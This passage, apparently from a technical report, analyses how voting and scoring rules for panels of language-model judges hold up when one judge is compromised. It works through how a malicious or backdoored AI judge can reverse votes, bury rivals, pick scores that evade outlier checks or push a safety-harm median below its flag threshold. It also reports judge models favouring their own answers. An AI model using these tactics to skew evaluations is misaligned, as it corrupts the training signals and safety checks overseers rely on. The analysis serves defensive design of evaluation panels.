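A compromised judge reverses its own votes rather than adding new ones. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for the fewest reversed votes needed to change the top-ranked model. Reversing three of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena was enough, as was reversing six of 49,938 votes in a dataset judged by language models. MT-Bench, a smaller dataset with expert annotators, required reversing 46 of 3,355 votes, or 1.4%.

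These figures overstate what an attacker could do, because the researchers picked the votes after seeing the whole dataset. Also, if three votes could change first place, the top two models were nearly tied. On the other hand, a fifth judge whose vote decides 15% of pairs could reverse ten times the share of labels needed to change first place even on MT-Bench. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found no consistent difference in sensitivity between rankings based on AI judges and those based on people.

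A developer can calculate how many corrupt votes a result can withstand. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives this number for each claim that one model beats another. At a confidence level the developer chooses, such as 95%, either the claim is true or more than that number of votes were corrupt. The guarantee holds even if the attacker reads every published number and saves its corrupt votes for one burst.

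Reversing a vote has about twice the effect of adding one, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. If a model wins a fraction ½ + δ of its comparisons, each new comparison lets the claim that it is better withstand up to about 2δ more added votes or δ more reversed ones. In 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, one clearly better model's lead over another withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 added votes, or half as many reversed ones. In the closest of the four pairs tracked, the lead withstood only about 200 added votes.

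The same arithmetic gives a rough test for a panel that compares two models over many prompts. If the developer pools the votes of five judges and one is compromised, up to 20% of the votes may be reversed. The leading model would need more than about 70% of the pooled votes for the developer to be sure that one judge hadn't created its lead.

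## Does a strategyproof rule stop a judge with malicious aims?

A strategyproof rule does not stop a judge with malicious aims. Majority voting on a single pair is strategyproof, yet one judge that always votes for the worse response can more than triple a five-judge panel's error rate, as the previous section showed. Its votes are sincere, because the attacker wants the worse response to win.

A strategyproof rule removes a judge's reason to lie about its preferences, but those preferences may still be malicious. A developer worried about corruption wants to limit how far the outcome can move when an attacker's ballot replaces the judge's accurate one.

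Nitzan, Paroush and Lampert (1980), in *Preference expression and misrepresentation in points voting schemes*, made a similar distinction. They measured how open various rules are to misreporting from any motive, and noted that the more common definition counts only misreports that get the voter an outcome it truly prefers. Any rule open to self-interested misreporting is also open to misreporting in general, but the reverse isn't always true.

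### How much of the harm comes from strategy

Suppose a panel uses a Borda count over *m* responses, and the attacker wants a target response to beat a particular rival. The compromised judge affects that contest through the point gap between the two on its ballot. Corruption changes this gap most when the accurate ballot ranks the rival first and the target last, which puts the target *m* − 1 points behind. A ballot that sincerely reports the attacker's preferences, with the target first and the rival second, puts the target one point ahead, a shift of *m* points. Burying the rival in last place raises the lead to *m* − 1, which adds *m* − 2 points to the shift.

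| Responses | Shift from accurate to sincere | Extra shift from burying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Even if a rule removed the whole gain from burying, more than half of the shift would remain in each row.

The split between corruption and burying depends on the accurate ballot and on what the attacker wants. If the judge would have ranked the rival first and the target second, corruption alone moves the gap by only two points, and burying can add another six when there are eight responses. But an attacker who wants a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may sincerely rank the refusal last. This ballot is identical to the burying ballot and does the same damage, but it contains no misreport for a strategyproof rule to discourage.

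Burying can still decide an election. Suppose four honest judges all rank A first and B second among eight responses, so A has 28 points and B has 24. If the fifth judge ranks B first and A second, A wins by 34 to 31. If it ranks B first and A last, B wins by 31 to 28. With only four responses, ranking A last would not be enough, and A would win by 12 to 11.

According to Berker and colleagues, a Borda lie is worth at most *m* − 2 extra sincere ballots, which equals the number of points gained by burying. Each extra copy of the attacker's sincere ballot gains the target at least one point on the rival, so *m* − 2 copies always do at least as much as the lie. On a panel, each extra copy means another corrupted judge with the same aim. In the eight-response example, the attacker would need four more such judges to be sure of winning without lying.

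For plurality, the corresponding maximum is (*n* − 1)/2, rounded up, where *n* is the number of judges. On a five-judge panel it is two, which is higher than Borda's whenever there are more than four responses. With thirteen judges and four responses, Borda's maximum is two and plurality's is six. Condorcet methods never have a higher maximum than plurality.

But the measure compares a lie only with the truth, so a rule can score badly on it and still protect the panel from a single bad judge. As in the earlier five-judge elections, one bad judge cannot defeat a response that a majority of judges honestly rank first under plurality, instant runoff or any Condorcet method, although all these rules are manipulable. Berker and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which rules that always follow a majority leave more room for powerful lies.

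Under plurality, too, a judge can do harm even when strategic voting doesn't help it. Plurality is strategyproof against an attacker who cares only about making one response win, but a judge that switches its vote from the rival to the target still moves the gap between them by two votes. Nitzan and colleagues called plurality "perfectly immune" to self-interested manipulation. That is too strong, because a judge can gain by voting for its second choice, as in the earlier example.

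*The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation* (1985) measures how often a change in a single voter's preferences changes the winner, and how often that change benefits the voter. If every ranking is equally likely, Borda is more sensitive than plurality on the first measure for any number of voters and options. On the second, this is certain only when there are few enough voters. The frequencies would be different on a panel of like-minded judges, but the first measure fits corruption better because corruption replaces a judge's preferences.

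### Strategyproof rules that rely on chance

Random dictatorship draws one ballot at random and returns its top response. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a judge's ballot either decides the outcome alone or has no effect. But a compromised judge still gets its favourite with probability 1/*n*, or 20% on a five-judge panel, when all the honest judges agree on a different response.

Random dictatorship and majority voting are both strategyproof on pairs. With four honest judges who are each right 80% of the time and a fifth who is always wrong, random dictatorship mislabels 36% of pairs, about twice the rate for majority voting.

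In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) considered rules that turn a set of rankings into a probability of winning for each option. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever utilities fit their true ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over unilateral rules, which each depend on only one voter's ballot, and duple rules, which each allow only two fixed options to win.

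The proof concerns a voter who swaps two neighbouring options in their ranking. Under a strategyproof rule, the option that moves up can gain probability only from the one it passes, and it can never lose any. Gibbard showed that the size of this transfer is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the voter's own ranking and gives the unilateral rules. The second depends only on how all the voters compare those two options and gives the duple rules.

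One rule built from duple rules draws two responses at random and takes a majority vote between them. It can return a bad response, because every judge might prefer a third one that wasn't drawn. If the developer requires that a response never win when every judge ranks some other response above it, this excludes the duple rules and leaves only a lottery over dictators. If the rule must also treat the judges equally, it has to be random dictatorship.

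Suppose four honest judges all submit A, B, C, D, and the compromised judge sincerely prefers D, C, B, A.

| Rule | Strategyproof? | Chance that A wins | Chance that D wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | 100% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | 80% | 20% |
| Majority vote on a random pair | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| Random ballot, then a random response weighted by its Borda points | Yes | 40% | 10% |

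The manipulable rule does best here. When the honest judges agree, the random-pair rule gives the attacker no influence, but it picks the honest judges' favourite only half the time, and would do so only a quarter of the time with eight responses.

The last rule in the table comes from *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* (Procaccia, 2010), a study of how closely a strategyproof lottery can imitate a familiar rule. It selects each response with probability proportional to its total Borda score. The winner's expected score is always slightly more than half the highest score. Picking a response at random already guarantees half, and Procaccia proved that the most any strategyproof rule can add to this guarantee shrinks toward zero as the number of responses grows. These are worst-case results, and a panel whose judges mostly agree would usually do better. But a developer who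 adopts such a rule accepts the risk of a random error on every item, including those with no attack, and trains the model on the results.

### Limiting influence directly

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) defines a scoring rule as *L*-Lipschitz resilient if discarding any one voter's scores changes each final score by at most *L*. *F* malicious voters can therefore move a final score by at most *F* × *L*, whatever they want or know.

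Resilience is separate from strategyproofness. The median is strategyproof in cases like the earlier response-length example, but Allouah and colleagues show that it isn't resilient for any *L*. If two honest judges' scores are far apart, a third judge can put the median anywhere between them. The mean isn't resilient either, because one extreme enough score can move it any distance when the scale has no limits.

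The proposed replacement for the median picks the number *z* that minimises *z*²/(2*L*) plus the sum of the distances from *z* to the voters' scores. Each voter pulls the result toward its own score with the same force, while the first term pulls it back toward zero like a spring. A smaller *L* makes the spring stiffer, so each voter moves the result less.

The cap applies to honest judges too. Suppose a five-judge panel starts from the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5. A unanimous panel has to move the result by two points to reach the top mark, so the cap *L* must be at least 0.4. Replacing one accurate ballot with a malicious one could then move the score by as much as 0.8, because it removes one ballot and adds another. A small panel therefore can't keep each judge's influence very low and still act on a unanimous verdict.

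A rule can also limit influence without being strategyproof. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) study voters who each report several numbers, as judges would if they gave separate scores for accuracy, safety and style. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. A colluding minority cannot move it to any point they choose. But a voter can sometimes bring it closer to their true target by reporting a different point, and the researchers proved that the factor by which this reduces the distance has no upper limit.

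A voter gains most from misreporting when the other reports fall almost along a line. The result then moves much more easily in some directions than in others, and the voter can exploit this by reporting a point away from their true target. Such gains require the target to be in a very precise place, so the researchers expect strong incentives to lie to be rare in practice. For a developer mainly concerned with the damage one bad judge can do, the limit on each judge's influence matters more than the lack of a strategyproofness guarantee.

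### What a strategyproof rule does offer

Under a strategyproof rule, the attacker's best ballot on an item depends only on its own preferences among the responses. The attacker can't improve that ballot by reading the other ballots, predicting which rival is close to winning, or learning the tie-break, so the developer can publish the rule and the ballots without helping the attacker vote better.

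Under a strategyproof rule, a malicious judge can't advance its aim more than by voting sincerely for it. A developer can therefore estimate the damage by picking a plausible aim, such as promoting one supplier's responses, replacing one judge's past ballots with sincere ballots for that aim, and running the rule again. Under a manipulable rule, the developer would also have to search for the ballot that best serves the aim on each item.

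How much a strategyproof rule helps depends on the attacker. In the eight-response Borda election, an attacker who sincerely ranked B first and A second would fail, while one who knew to bury A would succeed. A strategyproof rule helps by stopping the second attacker. But a backdoored judge that always favours the same kind of response, and never adapts, loses nothing under such a rule, because its fixed ballot is already the best one available.

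### Judges that rank their own family's responses

A supplier that controls a judge may care only about whether its own model's responses win. Judges often favour their own responses even without an attacker. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them, and scored every answer from 1 to 10 without seeing which model wrote it. Most models gave their own answers higher scores than the other models did, though several showed almost no gap or scored their own answers lower.

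On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark with known answers, the correlation with accuracy across the 12 models was 0.904 for scores from peers and 0.538 for scores the models gave themselves. That is good evidence for excluding self-scores when ranking models. It is weaker evidence about single labels. On 540 individual answers to the models' own questions, the correlation between peer scores and one human annotator's ratings was only 0.52.

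Margalit and colleagues point out that even when self-scores are excluded, a judge can still help itself by lowering its rivals' scores. Suppose models X, Y and Z score one another. X receives 8 and 7, while Y receives 9 from Z and 8 from X, so Y leads X by an average of 8.5 to 7.5. If X changes its score for Y from 8 to 1, Y's average falls to 5 and X overtakes it. The 12 models in the study were not trying to win, so it measured bias rather than this kind of strategy.

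*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) analysed strategic voting in which each agent can vote for any of the others, the rule selects a fixed number of agents, and each agent cares only about being selected. A rule is strategyproof here if an agent's votes never affect its own chance of selection. Selecting agents this way is called impartial selection.

An impartial selection rule that doesn't use randomness can reject the only agent with any votes. Suppose the rule must select one agent, and the only votes are from two agents who vote for each other. At least one of the two loses. If that agent withdraws its vote, it becomes the only agent with any votes, but it must still lose because its own votes can't affect its selection. Alon and colleagues proved that the same failure occurs however many agents the rule selects, unless it selects all of them.

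Randomness helps a strategyproof rule select popular agents. One such rule splits the agents into two groups at random and counts a vote only if the voter and the agent voted for are in different groups. To select one agent, it picks a group by a coin toss and takes the agent there with the most votes from the other group. On average, the winner has at least a quarter as many votes as the most popular agent, and the guarantee improves as more agents are selected. But a rule that must also withstand two cooperating agents can guarantee almost nothing beyond what random selection would.

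A strategyproof rule that splits the judges into two groups protects a panel only against judges that want to promote themselves. A judge in one group still helps choose the winner in the other, so an attacker who wants a particular rival to lose keeps some influence. Alon and colleagues distinguish their problem from leader election in distributed computing, where some participants are malicious and the aim is to select an honest one with at least a certain probability. A panel that suspects sabotage faces the leader election problem, and it needs a limit on how much any one judge can change the result.

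## How do rules for scores respond to a strategic judge?

Suppose five judges score one response from 1 to 10. The four honest judges give it 6, 7, 7 and 8. An attacker controls the fifth judge and wants a final score of 5.

| Fifth judge's score | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere: 5 | 6.6 | 7 |
| Strategic: 1 | 5.8 | 7 |

When the panel averages the scores, the attacker can bring the mean closer to 5 by exaggerating its own score. Moving that one score of the five from one end of the scale to the other shifts the mean by 9/5, or 1.8 points, whatever scores the other judges give.

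With the median, the fifth judge can only move the result between the two middle honest scores. Here both are 7, so it can't move the result. If the honest scores were 3, 5, 8 and 9, it could put the median anywhere from 5 to 8, a wider range than it could reach under the mean. The median therefore protects a panel well when the honest judges agree, but poorly when they split into two camps.

*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on legal consultations, uses the median of three judges. Its judges answer many small yes-or-no questions, so if two score an item 1 and the third scores it 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. In a comparison on 168,383 sets of three scores, switching to the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on the two dimensions that call for the most professional judgment.

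When the same benchmark excludes a judge from the same vendor as the model under test, it averages the scores of the two remaining judges. A compromised judge could then move a score by up to half the scale, so an attacker would do best on the items where the third judge is missing.

### Moulin's theorem

The median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, as the earlier example of response lengths showed. An attacker's preferences over scores are single-peaked if the attacker has an ideal final score and always prefers a result closer to it.

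*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with first showing this in 1948. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), Moulin studied rules in which each voter reports only its ideal point. He proved that every such rule that is strategyproof and efficient and treats voters equally is a median with some fixed ballots added. A rule is efficient if no other result would suit some voter better without suiting another worse. The developer sets the fixed ballots in advance, and there must be fewer of them than voters.

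A five-judge panel can therefore have up to four fixed ballots. If all four are 1, the median of the nine ballots is the lowest score any judge gave. If two are 1 and two are 10, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. The developer can also spread them evenly, at 2.8, 4.6, 6.4 and 8.2. The table gives the range of final scores that the fifth judge can produce under each rule.

| Honest scores | Mean | Median | Lowest score | Median with evenly spread fixed ballots |
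|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.8 to 7.6 | 7 | 1 to 6 | 6.4 to 7 |
| 1, 1, 10, 10 | 4.6 to 6.4 | 1 to 10 | 1 | 4.6 to 6.4 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8.2 to 10 | 10 | 1 to 10 | 8.2 to 10 |

The last three rules are all strategyproof, but they limit damage to very different degrees. Taking the lowest score lets one judge pull any response down to the bottom of the scale. With the evenly spread ballots, one judge can move the result by at most 1.8 points, the same limit as with the mean, but has no incentive to exaggerate. The ordinary median is still better when the honest judges agree, because the fifth judge then has no effect.

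When a panel has an even number of judges, many programs take the midpoint of the two middle scores. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this isn't strategyproof. Suppose three honest judges give 4, 6 and 8, and the attacker's ideal is 5. If the attacker reports 5, the result is 5.5, but if it reports 4, the result is 5. Adding one fixed ballot or always taking the lower of the two middle scores solves the problem.

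Sports judges often use a compromise, dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest. Under this rule, the fifth judge in the opening example could move the result only between 6.67 and 7.33, a much smaller range than under the plain mean. The rule is still not strategyproof, because a score that isn't dropped counts toward the average.

Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, explain the practice by the variety of judges' aims. A judge may want to give the grade it thinks right, may want the final grade to be right, or may have an outside motive, as a judge in the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Olympics did. They argue that organizers can't know these aims and that the aims change from one competition to the next. Moulin's theorem covers only the second aim, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who wants one response to beat another.

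### Choosing the response with the highest median

Balinski and Laraki, in *Judge*, propose grading every candidate separately and electing the one with the highest median, a method they call majority judgment. They note that a judge who thinks a candidate's median is too low can't raise it by giving a grade above their honest one, and that a judge who wants a candidate to receive a particular grade does best by grading honestly. But a judge may instead care about which candidate wins.

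Suppose four honest judges give response A scores of 6, 6, 9 and 9, and all give response B a 7. The attacker thinks A deserves 8 and B deserves 9.

| Fifth judge's ballot | Median of A | Median of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere: A 8, B 9 | 8 | 7 | A |
| Strategic: A 1, B 9 | 6 | 7 | B |

If the attacker votes sincerely, A gets exactly the score the attacker thinks it deserves, and B, the response the attacker prefers, loses. The attacker can make B win by voting strategically, which gives A the wrong score. Gibbard's theorem for scores implies that some failure of this kind must exist when there are three or more responses, and the example shows that exaggeration can help the attacker even with two.

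The attacker can elect B without giving an extreme score. Any score for A below 7 is enough, and a 6 would match what two of the honest judges gave, so a developer looking for outliers would find nothing odd in that ballot.

With only two responses, the attacker doesn't need to know the other ballots. Under the mean or the median, giving its preferred response the highest score and the other response the lowest is never worse than any other ballot. Under both rules, with three or more responses, the best score for the attacker's second choice depends on which rival is close to winning.

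The median still makes the attack harder than the mean does. On a panel with four honest judges and one compromised judge, the compromised judge can make B win outright only if the higher of B's two middle honest scores is above the lower of A's two. If all four honest judges give A 8 and B 7, A wins by 8 to 7 whatever the fifth judge does. Under the mean, the fifth judge could give A 1 and B 10, and B would win by 7.6 to 6.6. In general, the mean lets one judge on this panel overturn any lead of less than 2.25 points in the honest judges' average scores.

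The attacker regains some of this influence when candidates tie. Medians of whole-number scores are often equal, and ties can occur even on a fine scale. In a figure skating event that Balinski and Laraki analyse, nine judges gave scores in tenths of a point, and three of the six leading skaters had a median of 10.8. Majority judgment breaks a tie by removing one copy of the shared median from each candidate's scores and comparing the new medians, repeating if necessary.

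Suppose the four honest judges give A scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, and give B scores of 6, 7, 7 and 7. Both medians are 7 whatever scores the fifth judge gives. If it gives both responses 7, A wins on the last comparison, because its highest score is 8 and B's is 7. If it lowers A's score to 6 and still gives B 7, B wins on the second comparison, so a one-point change decides the label.

### Scores on several dimensions

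Many panels score accuracy, safety and style separately. The developer can take the median on each dimension (the coordinate-wise median), or treat each judge's scores as a point in space and take the geometric median, defined in the previous section.

The geometric median is like a ring with a rope to each judge's point. Every rope pulls with the same force, however far away the point is, and the ring comes to rest where the forces cancel. An extreme report therefore pulls no harder than a moderate one. In one dimension, the geometric median is just the median, and a judge can only pull up or down. In two or more dimensions, a judge can pull in any direction, and misreporting its ideal can bring the ring closer to that ideal.

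El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three voters in which a sincere report leaves the result about 1.15 times as far from the voter's target as the best misreport does. In general this ratio has no upper limit. But they proved that if the other voters' reports are independent draws from one smooth distribution over at least five dimensions, then with enough voters the ratio almost certainly stays below a limit. That limit depends on how stretched the distribution is, and it is low when the voters disagree about equally in every direction.

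That guarantee is of little use to a panel of three to thirteen judges, because it applies as the number of voters grows very large. The researchers also warn of a vicious cycle. A voter's best misreport exaggerates its position on the most polarised dimensions, so if every voter is strategic, the reports become more polarised and the incentive to exaggerate grows. This is a serious concern when people with rival interests vote, but much less so on a panel with one compromised judge, because the honest judges don't respond to the attack.

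The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if the attacker wants the result to be as close as possible to an ideal point. Reporting that point brings the result as close to it as the attacker can get in each dimension, which also minimises the total distance. Moulin had left the two-dimensional case as a difficult open problem. In 1984, Kim and Roush showed that, in two dimensions, the coordinate-wise median and its generalisations are the only strategyproof rules that treat voters equally and respond smoothly to small changes in their reports.

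Under the coordinate-wise median, two or more judges who coordinate can sometimes all gain by misreporting. The coordinate-wise median can also return a combination of values that makes no sense as a whole. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of three voters dividing a budget among three projects, where each voter wants to spend everything on a different project. The coordinate-wise median gives no money to any project, while the geometric median gives each a third. This is a smaller problem for labeler panels because quality scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

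### RoPoLL

Acharya and colleagues propose RoPoLL, a method that replaces the mean with the geometric median on panels of language models. They tested it on three benchmarks using 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3 have reference ratings from people, and UltraFeedback has ratings from GPT-4. The main comparisons used panels of three judges.

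For each response, the researchers randomly replaced each judge's scores with corrupted ones, at rates from 0% to 50%. They then measured the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the panel's result and the reference.

| Corrupted scores | Result |
|---|---|
| All zeros, as when software can't read a judge's output | The mean and the geometric median differed by at most 0.3 |
| The reference scores turned upside down | The same |
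| Each dimension set at random to the lowest or highest score | On HelpSteer 2 at a 30% rate, the error of a small panel was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean |
| Numbers far outside the scale | On HelpSteer 2 at a 40% rate, the error was about 9.2 with the geometric median and about 4,951 with the mean |

The small panel, with 38 billion parameters in total, also had a lower error than Mistral Large 3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters. Under the same 30% corruption, the panel's error was 1.18 and Mistral's was 1.55. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. When the researchers added unbiased noise in place of corrupted scores, the mean did slightly better.

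The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median on every type of corruption except the random extremes. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not using the mean, and a developer who wants a strategyproof rule loses little by taking the median on each dimension.

The largest number in the table is less impressive than it looks, because HelpSteer 2 uses a scale from 0 to 4 and scores with an error of 9.2 are useless too. At a 40% corruption rate, at least two of the three judges are corrupt on 35% of responses, and no rule can recover a good score when only one of the three is honest. By contrast, a three-judge panel with a single compromised member always has two honest judges.

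A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of reports an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. For the mean, one report is enough. For the geometric median, the share approaches 1/2 as the panel grows, which is the best possible for any rule whose result shifts by the same amount when every judge adds that amount to their scores. With the geometric median, a three-judge panel withstands one corrupt judge and a five-judge panel withstands two.

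Acharya and colleagues rely on a more precise guarantee, which holds whatever the corrupt judges report. If every honest judge's scores are within some distance of the truth, the geometric median is within a fixed multiple of that distance from the truth. The multiple is 1.03 with one corrupt judge out of five, 1.15 with one out of three, and 1.34 with two out of five.

The experiments are weaker evidence about an attacker than the guarantee is, because the corrupted scores come from fixed recipes rather than from a judge that looks for the most damaging ballot against the rule in use. To see why this matters, suppose the true scores on two dimensions are both 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and two honest judges report (2, 2) and (3, 3). The table gives the distance between the result and the truth.

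| Third judge's scores | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| (2, 2) | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first ballot is an extreme report like those the random-extremes test produces, and the geometric median handles it best. The second ballot copies an honest judge. It harms the geometric median as much as any ballot can here, and the rule loses its advantage over the coordinate-wise median. An attacker who optimised against the geometric median would submit scores that look ordinary.

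The case against the mean is also weaker when scores are bounded. The conference abstract states that averaging allows unbounded bias "from even a single corrupted judge", and the paper adds that this holds however large the panel is. The proof assumes that the corrupt judge can report a number as far from the truth as necessary, and it makes that number larger as the panel grows. On a scale from 1 to 10, one judge can move the mean by at most 1.8 points on a panel of five and by 0.7 on a panel of thirteen.

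The researchers' data include a few out-of-range scores, as low as −1 on the scale from 0 to 4, which the software had misread. A developer can reject anything outside the scale with one line of code. That leaves the 1.8 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two responses that every honest judge scores 8 and 7.

### Can two judges out of five corrupt a median?

In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) use five judges to score medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. The software takes the median score for each kind and flags the answer as critical if any median reaches 0.4. They state that up to two adversarial judges can't corrupt the verdict, because the result equals the median of the other three.

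Their worked example contradicts this. The question describes a girl with fever and a rash after a trip to Indonesia, and the answer under review diagnoses typhoid. The five judges scored the answer 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70 for informational harm. The median is 0.60, so the software flags it.

Suppose an attacker controls the judges that gave 0.60 and 0.70 and has both report 0. The scores become 0, 0, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, and the median falls to 0.30. The software no longer flags the answer on this dimension, and no other dimension was close to the threshold. The median of the three honest judges' scores is 0.50, which is above the threshold.

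Two bad scores cancel out if they fall on opposite sides of the three honest ones. If both judges push the same way, they can move the median to the lowest or highest honest score. The median is therefore only guaranteed to stay within the range of the honest scores, and that range can include the threshold.

One compromised judge could not have changed this verdict, because the median would have stayed at 0.50 or higher whichever judge the attacker controlled. The median also worked as intended in the original run, where the judge that gave 0.30 was the same model that had written the answer. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that the flag may be a false alarm, since the symptoms are a textbook case of typhoid.

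Flagging an answer when its median score reaches 0.4 on any one of seven dimensions also makes some attacks easier than others. To get a harmful answer passed, a compromised judge must bring the median below 0.4 on every dimension where it would otherwise reach that threshold. To block a harmless one, the judge needs to raise the median to 0.4 on only one dimension, which it can do wherever exactly two of the four honest judges gave 0.4 or more.

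## How much does strategic ranking gain under different rules?

A strategic judge can manipulate every reasonable ranking rule, but some rules give it far more chances than others. Researchers compare rules with two measures.

The Nitzan–Kelly index is the share of all possible profiles in which at least one judge could get a better outcome by misreporting its ranking. With *m* responses and *n* judges there are (*m*!)ⁿ profiles, so three judges ranking three responses can produce 216. The index treats them all as equally likely, an assumption called impartial culture.

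The other measure is the attacker's average gain in utility over many profiles, including those where no lie helps. Suppose an attacker values response A at 1, B at 0.6, C at 0.5 and D at 0, and a strategic ballot changes the winner from C to B. The gain is 0.1 of the distance between the attacker's best and worst outcomes. The index counts this profile the same as one where the winner changes from D to A.

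Both measures compare a strategic ballot with a sincere one. Neither includes the harm a malicious judge does by voting sincerely.

### How often a voter can gain

Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues (2011), in *An individual manipulability of positional voting rules*, calculated the index for ten rules, checking every profile for the smallest panels. These are their figures for three responses when ties go to the response earlier in the alphabet. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes the responses with below-average Borda scores.

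| Rule | 3 voters | 4 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 23.6% | 31.0% |
| Plurality | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| Nanson | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| Instant runoff | 11.1% | 9.3% |

The index counts a profile if any voter can gain, but an attacker controls only one judge. The chance that one particular judge can gain is at least the index divided by the number of judges and at most the index itself. For Borda with four judges, that is between 8% and 31%.

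How a rule treats ties matters a great deal on panels this small. If plurality returns all the tied responses together, its index for three voters is zero when voters compare sets of winners by their best member, and 22% when they compare them by their worst. As the number of voters grows, the index rises and falls in a cycle of two voters for Nanson's rule and six for instant runoff. No rule is therefore always the least manipulable, although Nanson's rule and instant runoff usually do best.

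*Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) found a wider gap with seven voters and three candidates, where the index was 29% for plurality and 9% for instant runoff. Aleskerov, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) treated profiles that differ only in who cast which ballot as one case and gave each case the same probability, which lowered the index. For up to 10,000 voters, Nanson's rule did best, instant runoff was close behind, and plurality did worst.

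Borda is worse than plurality in the table, so even which rule ranks last depends on the set-up. *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* (2022) warns against generalizing about a rule from its index under one assumed distribution of voters and one panel size.

### Neural networks as strategic voters

The index assumes the manipulator sees every ballot. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much a voter can gain with less information. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

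For each simulated election, the network received the manipulator's utilities and one piece of information about the sincere profile. There were six kinds:

- the number of first places each candidate has
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the majority matrix, which shows who beats whom head to head
- the margin matrix, which also shows by how many votes
- the majority matrix with the wins ordered from narrowest to widest
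- the winner or winners if everyone votes sincerely

The network then assigned a probability to every possible ranking (720 with six candidates) and submitted the most probable one. It could vote sincerely, but it could do worse than a sincere voter if it chose badly. As an upper bound, the researchers calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator that sees every ballot and always picks the best ranking.

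The voters came from three probability models. In the uniform model, each voter's utility for each candidate is an independent random number. In the Mallows model, voters' rankings vary randomly around a shared reference ranking. In the spatial model, voters and candidates are points on a plane, and voters prefer closer candidates.

The eight rules were plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Nanson and four other Condorcet methods. Black's rule picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is narrowest. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest win in each majority cycle and elects whoever is unbeaten. Stable Voting chooses among the Split Cycle winners when there are several.

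Borda was highly manipulable even by networks that saw only the majority matrix, and small networks could learn to manipulate it. Black's rule was also manipulable, but less so. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. In the spatial model, no network learned to gain anything against them or against Nanson's rule.

Under the other two models, the majority matrix was enough for large networks to gain something against all eight rules. The size of each majority added little, except against Borda and Black's rule. First-place counts were much less useful. With six candidates they helped against plurality and hardly at all against anything else.

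Some rules were much harder to manipulate with an odd number of voters. Networks could barely manipulate Stable Voting with 11 voters but did better with 10, because an even number of voters can split equally between two candidates, which gives a single voter more power. With three candidates and an even number of voters, the way instant runoff handles ties for the fewest first-place votes also made a large difference. A developer can avoid much of this by using an odd number of judges.

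The ideal manipulator gained more as the number of candidates rose from three to six. The networks' gains also grew, but often only up to four or five candidates, and fell further behind the ideal manipulator's. Asking judges to rank more responses therefore makes the best dishonest ranking more valuable, but harder to find without seeing the other ballots.

A network's failure to find a gain is weak evidence that a rule is safe, because the networks were small and a better-equipped attacker might succeed. The ceiling doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, so it is the better guide if the attacker may know the other ballots.

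### Why instant runoff looks safe with partial information

The networks gained little under instant runoff, but the ideal manipulator gained more under it than under Minimax or Split Cycle. The difference comes from the order of elimination, which depends on ballot details that summaries leave out.

Suppose the fifth judge on a panel sincerely ranks A, B, C and is considering B, A, C instead. The table shows two possible sets of honest ballots.

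| Honest ballots | Winner if the fifth judge submits A, B, C | Winner if it submits B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB, CAB | C | B |
| ABC, BCA, BCA, CAB | A | B |

Lying stops the judge's last choice from winning in the top row, but it stops the judge's first choice from winning in the bottom row. If the judge votes sincerely, both rows have the same majority matrix (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so an attacker who sees only that matrix can't tell whether to lie.

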